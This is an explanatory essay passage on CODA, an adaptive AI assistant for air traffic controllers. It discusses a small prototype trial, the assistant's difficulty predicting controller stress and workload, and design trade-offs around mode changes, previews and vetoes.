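Veyrié and colleagues didn't measure whether CODA improves performance, but a companion study did. Its coordinator presented the results in slides, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025). Four controllers used a working prototype in realistic simulations in Madrid in March 2025. Depending on the simulation, traffic built up steadily, declined after a busy period, or came in two sudden peaks.

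The prototype was simpler than the three-mode design. It assigned whole flights, rather than individual tasks, to an AI assistant, and it had two levels. At the low level, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, CODA assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload didn't change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the need to keep watching the flights the AI was managing. Any design that takes over routine work could have the second problem, because the operator may have to supervise the work instead of doing it.

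CODA's website gives a rosier account and lists workload among the improvements. The slides are more specific and more cautious, so they are the better guide. Neither account can support firm conclusions, because with four controllers, one person's good or bad day could change the averages a lot. The fall in conflicts also needs careful interpretation, because the AI was managing some of the aircraft in the trial. The three-mode design stays away from conflicts altogether, so any benefit would have to come from the attention it frees.

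The trial also exposed a weakness in the triggers. CODA's predictions of workload and fatigue agreed reasonably well with expectations, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and hardly varied. Predicting the controller's tasks was also difficult. According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, data limitations hampered the first model, and the researchers developed another approach. An assistant that misjudges when the controller will be busy may offer help during a lull and withhold it when traffic peaks.

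### Is an assistant that changes its own behaviour too hard to predict?

Operators learn what to expect from a fixed design, but an adaptive assistant may volunteer a remedy on Monday and stay silent in what looks like the same situation on Tuesday because sensor readings suggested the operator was less tired. Veyrié and colleagues accept that adaptation can cause surprise and mode confusion, in which people act as if the system were in a different mode. But they point out that leaving every change to the controller creates extra work, most of it during the busiest periods. As a compromise, CODA starts changes itself and lets the controller refuse or reverse them.

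Part of their answer is to keep the system simple and stable. Three modes are easier to remember than ten, and minimum times between changes stop CODA from switching rapidly between them. But this stability delays help. If an assistant must detect high demand for two minutes before it offers more help, it can still help with an overload 20 minutes away but not with one two minutes away.

The preview that controllers asked for should prevent many surprises by showing several minutes ahead that the mode is about to change. This suits air traffic, where flight plans reveal most of a peak before it arrives. It suits a power grid less well, because a storm may give an hour's warning, but no display can give five minutes' notice that a particular line will trip. When a line tripped, the assistant would have to change mode without a preview, just as the operator's phone started ringing.

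A veto protects only an operator who notices the message. In Proactive-Strong, a controller who misses the notification in effect agrees to what it proposes, and CODA enters that mode because it estimates that the controller needs relief. In one of the spacecraft experiments, a fixed time to veto made people check more carefully, but five seconds leaves hardly any time to check.

Designers could avoid the most dangerous kind of confusion by letting only some of the assistant's behavior adapt. A grid assistant could always apply the same rule for overload warnings and vary only how much routine work, such as logging, it offers to take over. An operator who lost track of the mode might then be surprised by a half-finished log entry, but wouldn't misread the assistant's silence about the second line.
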